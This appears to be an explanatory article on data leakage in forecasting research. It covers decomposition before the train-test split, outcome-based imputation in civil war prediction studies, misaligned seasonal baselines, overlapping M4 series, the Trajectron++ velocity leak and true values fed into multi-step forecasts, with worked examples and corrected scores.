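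The model was an LSTM that received the last 12 values and predicted the next one. Other versions also received components from empirical mode decomposition (EMD), a wavelet transform, or singular spectrum analysis (SSA). For the leaked versions, Jiang and colleagues decomposed the full series once. For each prediction in the causal versions, they decomposed only the values before the one being predicted. They repeated each experiment five times.

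The table below shows each forecast's MSE divided by that of the persistence forecast, so a forecast with a ratio above 1 did worse than repeating the last value.

| Series and time step | Plain LSTM | EMD, leaked | EMD, causal | Wavelet, leaked | Wavelet, causal | SSA, leaked | SSA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave height, 30 min | 0.87 | 0.19 | 1.35 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.006 | 1.08 |
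| Wind speed, 1 hour | 0.93 | 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| Humidity, 15 min | 0.97 | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.001 | 1.09 |
| Solar irradiation, 1 day | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.005 | 0.91 |
| Air pressure, 15 min | 0.78 | 0.16 | 1.24 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.006 | 0.83 |
| Air temperature, 15 min | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 0.012 | 1.04 |

(The published MSE of the plain LSTM on wave height, 35.76, is inconsistent with its own R² of 0.9836. The 0.87 above is the value that this R² implies.)

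The plain LSTM did much worse than every leaked version but better than every causal version. On four of the six series, all three causal versions also did worse than persistence.

Jiang and colleagues report that leaked singular spectrum analysis had the largest effect on wave height, reducing the error by 91.4 per cent. This figure matches the fall in RMSE, and the fall in MSE is over 99 per cent. Such scores are most clearly implausible for the solar series, because the next day's total irradiation depends heavily on clouds. The plain LSTM had an R² of 0.77 on this series, compared with 0.9986 when it was given leaked components from singular spectrum analysis.

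These effects are much larger than those Hewamalage and colleagues found in their random-walk test, where leaked empirical mode decomposition barely beat persistence. The forecast horizon probably explains much of the difference. They forecast 20 steps ahead, while the LSTM predicted only the next value, which a two-sided component reveals most directly.

The result is not limited to the LSTM. With leaked components from empirical mode decomposition, the MSE on wave height fell by 71 per cent for a simple feed-forward network and by 58 per cent for a transformer. Forecasting each component with its own model and adding up the results does not avoid the problem either, as the error with leaked components was even lower than for the LSTM that received all the components together.

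#### Why the fast components leak most

Jiang and colleagues also gave the LSTM one component at a time. With empirical mode decomposition, the highest-frequency component produced most of the false improvement, a few other fast components contributed, and the slow ones hardly mattered. This makes sense because a fast component measures how far a value departs from its immediate neighbours, including the next value. In the Haar example, the fast component is half the difference between today's flow and tomorrow's. A slow component averages over a long stretch, so no single future value affects it much.

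The wavelet results are consistent with this, even though the slow component leaked almost as much as the fast one. There were only two components, and the LSTM also received the raw series. Subtracting the slow component from the raw series gives the fast one, so the network had nearly the same information whichever component it received.

Singular spectrum analysis leaked the most of the three methods. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its use of the frequency content of the whole series, whereas empirical mode decomposition works from local peaks and troughs. Another, simpler reason may be that, away from the ends of the record, singular spectrum analysis is a weighted average with fixed weights, like the three-point average but longer, which a network can learn to reverse. The curves in empirical mode decomposition change with every new peak, so exact values are harder to recover.

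#### How strong the negative result is

The leaked scores are clear evidence of inflation. The finding that causal decomposition doesn't help is less certain, because the description of the training data is ambiguous. One diagram's caption recommends causal components for both training and testing, but the methods section describes decomposing the whole training set at once. If the LSTM trained on components that contained later training values, it learned to rely on information that was missing at test time. That alone could explain why the causal versions did worse than the plain LSTM.

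Jiang and colleagues offer a different explanation. On series with sharp fluctuations, the causal versions reacted less to sudden changes than the plain LSTM did, perhaps because components taken from the past make the network more likely to continue old patterns. Jiang and colleagues also note that they tested only three typical decomposition methods and that others may behave differently.

### Ways to decompose without future data

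A causal component is computed only from past values, so it adds no information beyond the full past record. It can still make a pattern easier to learn, or bring older history into a short lookback window. Whether decomposition is worth the effort depends on the series and on how the researcher handles the boundary.

#### One-sided wavelets

Quilty recommends the à trous algorithm and the maximal overlap discrete wavelet transform, two wavelet methods whose filters use only present and past values. With these methods, the boundary effect occurs only at the start of the record, and the researcher can delete the affected values. The Montreal models used up to six levels and filters of up to 14 coefficients, so the number of days to delete is (2⁶ − 1) × (14 − 1) + 1 = 820, about a quarter of the 3,230 days available for training.

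The choice of software function can introduce leakage. The maximal overlap transform computes its coefficients from only current and past values, but multiresolution analysis, a further step that converts them into components that sum to the series, uses future values. Researchers who want to forecast the components separately and add up the results therefore need the à trous algorithm, which produces additive components without using future values. The leaky model in the Montreal comparison differed from the causal one only in the multiresolution step.

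The causal wavelets cut the MSE in Montreal by about 21 per cent compared with the best model without decomposition, and the advantage generally grew with the horizon, up to 14 days. This is the best numerical evidence for causal decomposition, but the comparison favoured the wavelets in two ways. Quilty reports the best results from 14,420 models, with many more combinations of settings for wavelets than for the alternatives, and the best score from a search that large can be partly luck. The wavelet coefficients also used data from up to 820 days back, while the inputs themselves had lags of at most 14 days. Some of the gain may therefore come from the older data, which a forecaster could also include through simple seasonal averages.

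Causal wavelets raised the efficiency of linear regression from 0.842 to 0.916, but several nonlinear models did worse with them than without them.

#### Repeating the decomposition at each origin

A researcher can also keep a two-sided method and rerun it at every forecast origin, using only the data available at that point. This excludes future flows, but it requires hundreds or thousands of decompositions, and the model must work with values from the distorted end of the record. Fang and colleagues, who propose this stepwise procedure, found empirical mode decomposition unsuitable for it because the number of components can change as the record grows, so a model trained with seven inputs may later have eight.

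Applying the procedure only to the test period also causes a problem. If the researcher decomposes the training period all at once, the training inputs come mostly from its interior, where the components are undistorted, and they contain information from later training values. The test inputs all come from the end of a record, where the components are distorted. The test score is not inflated, but the model has learned from inputs unlike any it will receive in use.

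Zuo and colleagues designed a partial remedy for this mismatch. They decomposed the Wei River flows up to 1998 together, then added the later months one at a time, repeating the decomposition and keeping only the newest sample each time. They mixed the samples from 1999 to 2008 into the training data so that the model, a support vector regression, also learned from distorted inputs, and kept 2009 to 2018 for the test. At three stations, they report better forecasts than those from models without decomposition and models using one-sided wavelets. Quilty supplied the code for those wavelets and also refereed the paper. One-sided wavelets were at a disadvantage here because four levels with a filter of 20 coefficients would make 286 of only 792 months unusable.

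#### Padding and separate windows

*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a paper on electricity load, describes two further solutions, one of which is to train a simple model to extend the series beyond its end and then decompose the extended series, so that the distortion falls mainly on the added values. Zhang and colleagues tested such extensions in 2015 and suggested that a well-designed one could improve forecasts. Quilty objects that any such correction is itself a model and adds its own errors to the input.

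The other solution is to decompose each lookback window separately. *VMDNet* (2025), a model for electricity demand, does this with variational mode decomposition. Each window's components depend only on the values in that window, so no future values can affect them. Training and test inputs also have the same distortion, which avoids the mismatch in the Wei River data. However, every window has two ends, and in a short window boundary effects can affect a large share of the values.

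### Whether the practice persists

Both the error and the warnings about it have spread well beyond hydrology. The 2021 paper on electricity load states that most forecasting studies that use decomposition do not apply it properly. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 papers from various disciplines that decompose the full dataset once and then divide the components into training and test sets. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes decomposition as a widely used and powerful technique, with examples that include electricity load and oil prices. Those models may have used causal components, so popularity alone is not evidence of leakage. *VMDNet* (2025) still treats leakage from decomposition as a problem that a new energy model has to solve.

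Nobody appears to have counted how many papers from 2025 or 2026 on wind, energy or finance still decompose signals before the split. Jiang and colleagues call the error widespread in their abstract, but in their results section they describe a "small but non-negligible possibility" that it affects a broad range of research.

Their evidence from the literature is indirect and comes from published charts and descriptions. A paper on monthly rainfall, for example, charts components with 660 points each and describes the first 495 points as training data and the other 165 as test data. The components therefore span both periods, as they would if the researchers had decomposed the whole record before splitting it. A causal procedure would produce a new set of components at every forecast origin, which no single chart of 660 points could show.

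## Civil war predictions with missing values filled in using test data

Most datasets have missing values, and many models can't run until these are filled in. Imputation fills them in with estimates based on the values that are present. Like decomposition, it is easiest to run once over the whole dataset, but the estimates can then contain information about the outcomes the model has to predict.

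Simple interpolation can leak future values within a single series. Suppose today's reading is missing and a researcher fills it with the average of yesterday's and tomorrow's. If yesterday's reading was 10 and the filled value is 13, tomorrow's must be 2 × 13 − 10 = 16. Repeating the last recorded value instead would be causal preprocessing, because it uses only past data. The interpolation leak affects only forecasts made next to a gap, so it matters little when gaps are rare.

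*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) documented a far larger effect in political science, where missing values were common and the imputation used the outcomes directly.

### Predicting the start of a civil war

Three of the papers that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined use a dataset that Hegre and Sambanis published in 2006. Each of its 7,140 rows describes one country in one year, with inputs such as income per head, population, level of democracy and agricultural exports as a share of GDP. The outcome is whether a civil war began, which happened in only 115 rows. About 17 per cent of the dataset's values are missing, including half of the figures for agricultural exports.

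A model that always predicts peace is right 98.4 per cent of the time on these data, so researchers usually report the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that ranks every year in which a war began as riskier than every other year.

Political scientists have long used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. In its basic form, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as an input grows. A random forest averages many decision trees, which split the data at thresholds, so it can single out a narrow range of an input's values. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) concluded that random forests predicted the onset of civil war significantly better than three versions of logistic regression. Three later papers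 also reported that complex models beat logistic regression: Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang's comment on the 2016 paper (2018), and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019).

### How the outcome gets into the inputs

Muchlinski and colleagues filled in the missing values with rfImpute, a function in the programming language R. It first fills each gap with a rough guess, such as the column's median, and grows a random forest that predicts the outcome from the inputs. It then replaces each guess with an average over the other rows, weighted toward those most similar according to the forest, and repeats the process. Because the forest learns to separate war from peace, a war row gets values typical of other war rows.

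The invented table below simplifies this to a plain average over the training rows with the same outcome.

| Row | Part | Outcome | Agricultural exports, % of GDP | Filled using outcomes | Filled without outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training | War | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| B | Training | War | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | Training | War | missing | 12 | 9 |
| D | Training | Peace | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| E | Training | Peace | 2 | 2 | 2 |
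| F | Training | Peace | missing | 6 | 9 |
| G | Test | War | missing | 12 | 9 |
| H | Test | Peace | missing | 6 | 9 |

The recorded values overlap, with one war at 8 and one peaceful year at 10, and neither test row has a recorded value. Yet a tree that learns from rows C and F to predict war at 12 and peace at 6 will classify both test rows correctly, because the researcher used their outcomes to fill in the missing values. A forecaster could not do this before knowing whether war broke out. If the researcher instead fills every gap with the training average of 9, rows G and H are identical and no model can tell them apart.

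Kapoor and Narayanan found the same pattern in the real data. The recorded export shares for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the imputed ones fell within narrow ranges that did not overlap. A random forest can learn such a range, whereas logistic regression can't isolate one in the middle of the scale. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this is why the leak helped the random forest more.

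Kapoor and Narayanan also ran a simulation with equal numbers of war and peace cases and a single input, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 1 for war and 0 for peace. The best possible rule predicts war when the input is above 0.5, and it is right 69 per cent of the time. Deleting 95 per cent of the values should reduce that to about 51 per cent. But when they filled the gaps by running rfImpute on the training and test data together, the random forest's accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

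### The scores before and after correction

Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers published between 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and used separate test data, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. For each of these four, Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the published results, then corrected the leak and kept the rest as close to the original as they could.

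Three of the four had imputation leaks. The table gives the AUC of the best model of each type.

| Paper | Complex model, published | Logistic regression, published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The drop from 0.94 to 0.64 is enormous next to the negligible effect of scaling with test data in Roth's experiments.

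#### A test set with almost no data

Muchlinski and colleagues tested their models on 896 country-years after 2000, which included 19 civil war onsets. They did not report that more than 95 per cent of the input values in this test set were missing. Of the 90 inputs, 70 had no recorded value in any row. The forest's inputs were therefore almost entirely values that rfImpute had filled in using the test outcomes.

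To correct the error, Kapoor and Narayanan switched to another R package, mice, which can learn how to fill gaps from the training rows alone. They caution that a test set with 95 per cent of its values missing is a poor basis for measuring performance, even without a leak. The corrected scores remove the evidence that the random forest was better, but with only 19 onsets they don't establish that logistic regression is better. By the usual formula, an AUC of 0.64 with that many onsets has a standard error of about 0.07.

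#### Reuse of the imputed dataset

Instead of using that test set, Colaresi and Mahmood, as well as Wang, made new training and test sets from the training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had already imputed. Because the imputation came before this split, outcomes from the new test rows had influenced the imputed values.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the original 2006 data and ran rfImpute separately on the training and test data. In Colaresi and Mahmood's comparison, which tested on the years after 1988, the best random forest's AUC fell by 0.16, while the logistic regression's rose by 0.02. In Wang's comparison, which used cross-validation and so mixed earlier and later years, the AUC advantage of boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan replaced cross-validation with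 a chronological split, logistic regression had the higher AUC, at 0.80 against 0.77.

These corrected scores may still be too high. The function rfImpute needs the outcomes to run, so even a test set imputed on its own contains some information about them. Kapoor and Narayanan also call the scores a possible upper bound, because a forecaster may receive cases one at a time and be unable to fill in a whole test set together.

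The imputed dataset had another fault. It lists 777 country-years as peaceful for which the 2006 original has no outcome at all.

#### Inputs that record the war itself

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's paper, which is mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions, has a different problem, a clear case of target leakage. For their civil war example, they used every column of an older dataset except the target as an input. Some of these columns counted the civil wars in progress according to other researchers' lists, and others were blank unless a war had begun.

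Kapoor and Narayanan removed these columns and used earlier values for four others that a war can affect, such as population and income per head. Accuracy fell from 99.0 to 97.4 per cent for the boosted trees and from 98.7 to 97.2 per cent for logistic regression. A persistence forecast, which predicts that each country will repeat the previous year's outcome, was right 97.5 per cent of the time, and no corrected model beat it. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had compared their models only with a constant prediction of peace, which was right 86.1 per cent of the time. Persistence does well because their target was whether a war was under way, although their abstract describes the task as predicting the onset of wars.

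#### Missing estimates of uncertainty

Nine of the 12 papers gave no confidence intervals or significance tests when comparing models. Kapoor and Narayanan closely examined one of these, a 2020 paper by Blair and Sambanis whose test data contained 11 civil war onsets. The proposed model had an AUC of 0.85, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. It was not significantly better than any of the four models it was compared with, so its claimed advantage was unsupported even though the paper had no leakage.

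### Why earlier checks missed the leak

Other researchers had already examined the 2016 paper. In *Adventures in Replication*, Gill (2019), editor of the journal that published the paper, reports that his staff had rerun the analysis without finding the errors that critics later identified. In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018) objected that Muchlinski and colleagues had used the same cross-validation both to tune their models and to estimate the error. Wang noticed that a published curve implied an AUC of 0.97, while the text gave 0.91.

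Muchlinski and colleagues replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018). They admitted that two figures were wrong, that they had posted the wrong code and data for the post-2000 test, and that they had then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the analysis, got similar results and stood by their findings. Neither critique had mentioned the imputation, so the reply didn't address it, and the revised code still contained the leak.

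Muchlinski et al. defended their work by pointing out that Colaresi and Mahmood had also found random forests to be more accurate. But Colaresi and Mahmood had used the dataset that Muchlinski et al. imputed, so their result was not independent confirmation. Wang reused the same data too, despite setting out to find faults in the original work.

Kapoor and Narayanan found all four leaks by reading the code. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier draft of their study, they explain that neither the text of the papers nor a successful rerun would have exposed the leaks. The scores were a clue, however, because they consider an AUC well above 0.9 for civil war onset implausible on its face. They thank Muchlinski, Wang and Aaron Kaufman for responding to drafts but do not report the responses.

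### Leakage in other fields

The 2023 paper also collects 22 reviews, from 17 other fields, that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

Four entries on that list carry the label "temporal leakage", which means that the model trained on data from later than the test cases:

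| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers affected | Other leaks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 | None |
| IT operations | 9 | 3 | None |
| Civil war prediction | 12 | 4 | Joint preprocessing, illegitimate inputs |
| Law | 171 | 156 | Illegitimate inputs, related cases in training and test data |

The list doesn't give the number of papers with each type of leak, so the 156 law papers may not all involve models trained on later data. Some entries with other labels also involve prediction over time. In one medical paper, a model predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, using inputs that included drugs that treat it.

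The totals can't show how common errors are, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. Kapoor and Narayanan regard them as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The list has no entry for hydrology, for instance, despite the critiques of decomposed streamflow data. The counts also depend on judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected in their 2022 preprint, but only 16 in the 2024 list. They also define leakage broadly, to include test samples that don't represent the population of interest.

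### Model info sheets

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet" of 21 questions and attach it to the paper, so that such errors are exposed before publication. Researchers must explain how they kept training and test data apart at every step, including preprocessing, and why each input is legitimate. They must also justify their choice of test data and, for forecasts, show that all of it is later than the training data. Muchlinski and colleagues would have had to describe their imputation to answer the questions on preprocessing, and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen would have had to defend using a count of ongoing wars as an input.

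Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheets on the four civil war papers and concluded that the sheets would have revealed every leak. This is weak evidence, because they already knew what the leaks were. A better test would give completed sheets to referees who didn't know about the leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, that a wrong answer may give false reassurance, and that authors and referees need some expertise in machine learning. Imputing a whole dataset at once is standard practice in studies that explain past wars rather than predict new ones, so a political scientist could describe it on a sheet in good faith and a referee from the same field could accept it.

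To support the use of checklists in general, they cite a 2017 review that linked one to better reporting in preclinical biomedical research. Better reporting makes leaks easier to spot, but it doesn't measure how many remain. Since then, Kapoor, Narayanan and researchers from several disciplines have published broader guidelines in the journal *Science Advances*, as Princeton University announced in *Science has an AI problem* (2024). *Bridging Discovery and Treatment* (2025), a review of cancer biomarkers, recommends similar checks for medical studies. These publications are evidence that the idea is being taken up, but they don't show that leaks have become less common.

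## Forecasts lined up with the wrong dates

Forecasting code finds values by position, such as 24 places back or one place ahead. If a position is wrong, or if two series start on different dates, the model can receive a value from after the forecast origin. This can happen even when the data are complete and the researcher has split and scaled them correctly.

### Repeating the last season

Many series have a daily or weekly cycle, so a simple baseline predicts that each hour of tomorrow will match the same hour of today. For a cycle of L steps, researchers often write this as

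ŷ(t+h) = y(t+h−L)

With hourly data and a daily cycle, L is 24. The forecast for 5 hours ahead copies y(t−19), which is in the past. The forecast for 30 hours ahead copies y(t+6), which is not. The formula is valid only for horizons up to L, and beyond that it reads the answers. The causal version goes on repeating the last complete cycle before the origin:

ŷ(t+h) = y(t − L + 1 + ((h−1) mod L))

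"mod L" means the remainder after division by L. For 30 hours ahead, 29 mod 24 is 5, so the forecast copies y(t−18), the value 48 hours before the target.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made this error themselves, caught it, and described it in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* They were studying whether forecasting models benefit from retrieving data older than their lookback window, and used the repeated cycle as a control. At a horizon of 336 hours with a 24-hour cycle, the short formula copies true future values for 312 of the 336 outputs, or 93 per cent. On ETTh2, a set of hourly transformer readings, the leaky baseline's MSE was 15 per cent lower than that of the neural networks in the comparison, while the causal baseline's was 6 per cent higher.

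Whether a line of code leaks data can depend on the forecast horizon. With a weekly cycle of 168 hours, the same line leaks nothing at a horizon of 96 hours, but at 336 hours half of its outputs contain leaked data.

The leak's effect depends on how much the series drifts. In the leaky version, every copied value is 24 hours older than its target. In the causal version, the gap grows from 24 hours on the first day to 336 on the fourteenth, averaging 180. If the series repeats exactly every day, the leak makes no difference. On a random walk, the MSE of a copied value is proportional to the gap, so the leak would cut the MSE by 87 per cent. ETTh2 has a strong trend and a weak daily cycle, so it lies between these extremes. The two percentages imply that the leak cut its MSE by about a fifth.

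Cakiroglu and colleagues noticed the error when they used the validation data to choose the best lag for each variable and got 2 for every smooth one. Under the leaky formula, a lag of 2 copies the value two steps before the target at every horizon, and in a smooth series that value hardly differs from the target. Such a short lag makes no sense for a variable with a strong daily cycle. It doesn't prove a leak by itself, though, because repeating the last two values is close to persistence, which is the best forecast for a random walk.

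They corrected the formula before publishing any scores. In their study, the leak would have made a baseline look more accurate than it was, and the neural networks look worse by comparison. The same formula in a proposed model would have produced a false improvement.

### Series that end on different dates

In the M4 forecasting competition of 2018, entrants did not know the dates. The organisers supplied 100,000 series, of which 4,227 were daily, and asked for the next 14 values of each daily series. They kept those values secret until the competition ended, which Hewamalage and colleagues consider an effective protection against leakage. But the daily series ended on different dates, so a series that ran to 2012 could show what happened next in a related one that stopped in 2010.

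*Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes an entry that benefited from this. Its method, called the correlator, correlates the last 14 values of a series with every 14-day stretch, in any of the daily series, that has at least 14 more days after it. It then takes the 14 days that follow the best match and rescales them to the level and spread of the series to be forecast.

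Here is the same calculation with three values instead of 14. Series A ends with 10, 12 and 11. Somewhere in series B are the values 100, 120 and 110, followed by 130. The correlation is perfect, and B's values have a mean of 110 and ten times the spread of A's. The forecast for A is therefore

11 + (130 − 110)/10 = 13

The team used such a forecast only if the correlation was at least 0.9999 and the forecast did not vary much more than the series had in its last 14 days. For the other series, they used the median of five simpler forecasts, including persistence.

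The competition's score is the average of two error measures, each divided by the error of persistence, so persistence scores 1 and lower is better.

| Forecasts for all 4,227 daily series | Score |
|---|---|
| Median of five methods, no correlator | 0.995 |
| The team's actual entry, which had two bugs | 0.930 |
| Correlator, threshold 0.9999, bugs fixed | 0.903 |
| The same, using only past values | 0.917 |
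| Correlator, threshold 0.999, bugs fixed | 0.863 |
| The same, using only past values | 0.895 |

Persistence is hard to beat on daily series. One of the competition's benchmarks, an average of three smoothing methods, scored 0.979. But the corrected correlator scored 0.092 on the 518 series where it found a match at the higher threshold, an error about 91 per cent below that of persistence.

#### How much of the gain came from the future

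After the competition, the organisers published the start dates, so Ingel and colleagues could check which matches came from later dates. These made up 26 per cent of the cases where they had used the correlator. Without these cases, the correlator's improvement over the other five methods falls from 0.092 to 0.078 at the higher threshold and from 0.132 to 0.100 at the lower one. These matches therefore account for 15 to 24 per cent of the gain.

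Ingel and colleagues attribute the rest to faults in the data, so it doesn't show that the method can forecast. They searched for longer matches and found 1,004 series whose final stretch closely matched a stretch elsewhere, in some cases for around 4,000 days. Only 23 matched another series on the same dates, as two related series would. Another 202 matched in pairs, with the end of each series resembling the beginning of the other, as if someone had cut a series in two and swapped the halves. Twelve ended by repeating their own beginnings.

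The remaining 767 matched another series on different dates. In one example, two series supposedly start on the same day but agree almost perfectly only after one is shifted in time. Ingel and colleagues suspect that some of the published start dates are wrong. If so, the 26 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it depends on those dates.

They recommend that future competitions supply the dates with the series so that entrants can avoid using later data. This relies on the entrants' good will, because the dates would also make the overlap easier to exploit. Organisers could instead end every series on the same date, which would remove the overlap but not the duplicated data. A model trained on all the series together, or pretrained on related ones, can pick up the same information without a matching routine.

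### Labels and inputs shifted by a step

Suppose a series runs 10, 12, 15, 11, and a model uses two consecutive values to predict the next. The correct training examples are 10 and 12 with the label 15, and 12 and 15 with the label 11. If the code starts the labels one place too early, the labels become 12 and 15, which are already the last values in the two inputs. A model that copies the last value in each input then has an error of zero.

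The shift is less obvious with a longer horizon. Only the first label is already in the input, but every later label is one step closer to the input than reported, which makes it easier to forecast. In the artificial series with a coefficient of 0.8, the lowest possible MSE for a supposed two-step forecast would be 1.00 instead of 1.64.

Merging data from different sources can also shift the inputs in time. A rainfall total labelled 09:00 may cover the hour before nine o'clock or the hour after. If it covers the hour after but a researcher assumes it covers the hour before, a flood forecast made at nine uses rain that hasn't fallen yet.

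#### A pedestrian model that saw two steps ahead

A well-documented case comes from *Trajectron++* (2020), which introduced a model that predicts the paths of pedestrians and vehicles. Besides a pedestrian's past positions, the model received velocities and accelerations calculated from them. The code used np.gradient, a function in a standard Python library. Except at the two ends of a series, this function takes the difference between the next value and the previous one. With a time step of 1, the velocity is

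v(t) = (x(t+1) − x(t−1)) / 2

Acceleration is computed the same way from the velocities, so a(t) depends on v(t+1), which depends on x(t+2). For example, a pedestrian might move through positions 0, 1 and 2, then speed up and reach 4 and 7. If the forecast starts from position 2, np.gradient gives a velocity there of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The model can reverse this to get the next position, 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. The velocities one step before and after the origin are 1 and 2.5, so the acceleration is 0.75, and a similar calculation recovers the position after that, 7. If the researcher cuts the series at the origin before calling np.gradient, the function has no later positions to use.

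The error spread to other models that reused the code. *Issues in dataset preprocessing and ADE/FDE results* (InhwanBae, 2022), a report on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes it in one of them, DisDis. InhwanBae had tried to reproduce the DisDis results, got somewhat different scores and traced the difference to preprocessing code from an early version of Trajectron++. Other users had already reported the problem in Trajectron++, and its developers had fixed it. When InhwanBae retrained DisDis without the leak, it still beat comparable models. The DisDis author promised to rerun all the experiments and later updated the published results.

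The correction was large for Trajectron++ itself. Papers in this field usually have a model predict 20 paths and score only the best one, reporting its average distance from the true path over 12 steps and its distance at the last step. The original scores were 0.19 and 0.41 metres. *MGF* (2024), which proposes a later model, lists corrected scores of 0.31 and 0.52. The leak had reduced the average error by 39 per cent and the final error by 21 per cent. The larger effect on the average makes sense if knowing the next two positions helps most with the nearest steps. The lowest average error in the MGF comparison is 0.21, so the uncorrected model would still have ranked first on that measure four years later, whereas the corrected score places it behind six other models.

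### True values fed into multi-step forecasts

A model trained to predict one step ahead can forecast further by treating its own predictions as observations, but errors then accumulate. *Beyond One-Step-Ahead Forecasting* (2014), a study of crude oil prices, explains that the forecast for step h uses h − 1 predicted values, and that every input is a prediction once h − 1 reaches the length of the lookback window.

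In a retrospective test, the code has access to the true values as well as the predictions. If it feeds the true values back into the model instead of the predictions, a forecast labelled "96 steps ahead" consists of 96 separate one-step forecasts. The table shows three steps for the artificial series, whose best one-step forecast is 0.8 times the last value. The last value before the forecast origin is 2.0.

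| Steps ahead | Actual value | Forecast from own predictions | Forecast from true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.28 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.02 | 2.72 |

The MSE is 2.88 for the real three-step forecast and 1.00 for the other.

This mistake is easy to make because true values are legitimate inputs during training. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) explains this practice, called teacher forcing. It speeds up training, but the model never learns to handle its own errors, so its forecasts may go wrong when it has to use its earlier forecasts as inputs. Leaving teacher forcing on during testing hides this weakness.

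The weakness can be severe. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a replication of a model that predicts a robot's movements, a version trained only on one-step forecasts from true values had 6.35 times the error of the study's central version at 368 steps. The originally released model was the most accurate at 1 and 8 steps, but a reimplementation beat it at 368. A test that supplies true values at every step would not show this reversal.

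Supplying true values isn't an error if the paper reports the result as a one-step forecast. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning* (2023), which predicts events from a database of dated facts, defines a single-step and a multi-step test. The single-step test adds the true facts for each date to the history before the model predicts the next date. The multi-step test adds the model's own predictions instead, and researchers consider it harder. Scores from the two tests therefore can't be compared.

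Models that keep learning during the test can also be updated with errors that are not yet known. Suppose a model forecasts days 101 to 110 from day 100. On day 101, only the first of the ten errors is known. If the code updates the model with all ten, the model has already been trained on days 102 to 110 when it makes its forecast on day 101. For this reason, one of the criteria for such models in *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets* (2025) is that neither the update nor the running score may use later samples.

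### Error plotted against horizon

Most papers report one average error over all steps of the horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that researchers can also score each step separately, and that an average over a long horizon mixes very different forecasts. Plotting the error against the number of steps ahead makes misaligned dates much easier to see. The table gives the lowest possible normalised MSE for the artificial series, first without a leak and then with three of the errors described above.

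| Steps ahead | No leak | Labels one step early | Next two values in the input | True values fed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Average over 96 steps | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Labels that start one step early make the error zero at the first forecast step and shift the rest of the error curve one step to the right. This lowers the 96-step average by only 0.01, which no referee would notice. With two future values in the input, as in Trajectron++, the error is zero for the first two steps. When the code feeds in true values at each step, the error curve is flat because every forecast is only one step ahead.

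The leaky seasonal baseline also has a flat error curve, since each copied value is one cycle older than its target. The causal version gets worse with each new cycle if the series drifts. On ETTh2, Cakiroglu and colleagues report that the causal version's MSE rises from 0.391 over 96 hours to 0.532 over 336. In the M4 data, a forecast copied from a near-duplicate should stay close to the truth for all 14 days, while the error of a persistence forecast grows. Seeing this would require plotting the matched series separately, because they made up only 12 per cent of the daily series.

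Correctly aligned forecasts can also produce a flat error curve. For road traffic, which follows a regular cycle, the causal seasonal baseline's MSE rises only from 0.519 to 0.542 over the same two horizons. It is therefore best to compare a suspect model's curve with a simple baseline's curve on the same series. A reliable curve also requires many forecast origins, since each origin gives only one error per step.

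Two published figures are sometimes enough to cast doubt on a result. *Trajectron++* questions the results of an earlier pedestrian model, Social Attention, because on one of the five test datasets its error at the last of 12 steps was about 12 times its average error. The 12 errors add up to 12 times the average, so the other 11 would have to be about zero. This could come from a leak or from a mistake in the reported figures, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

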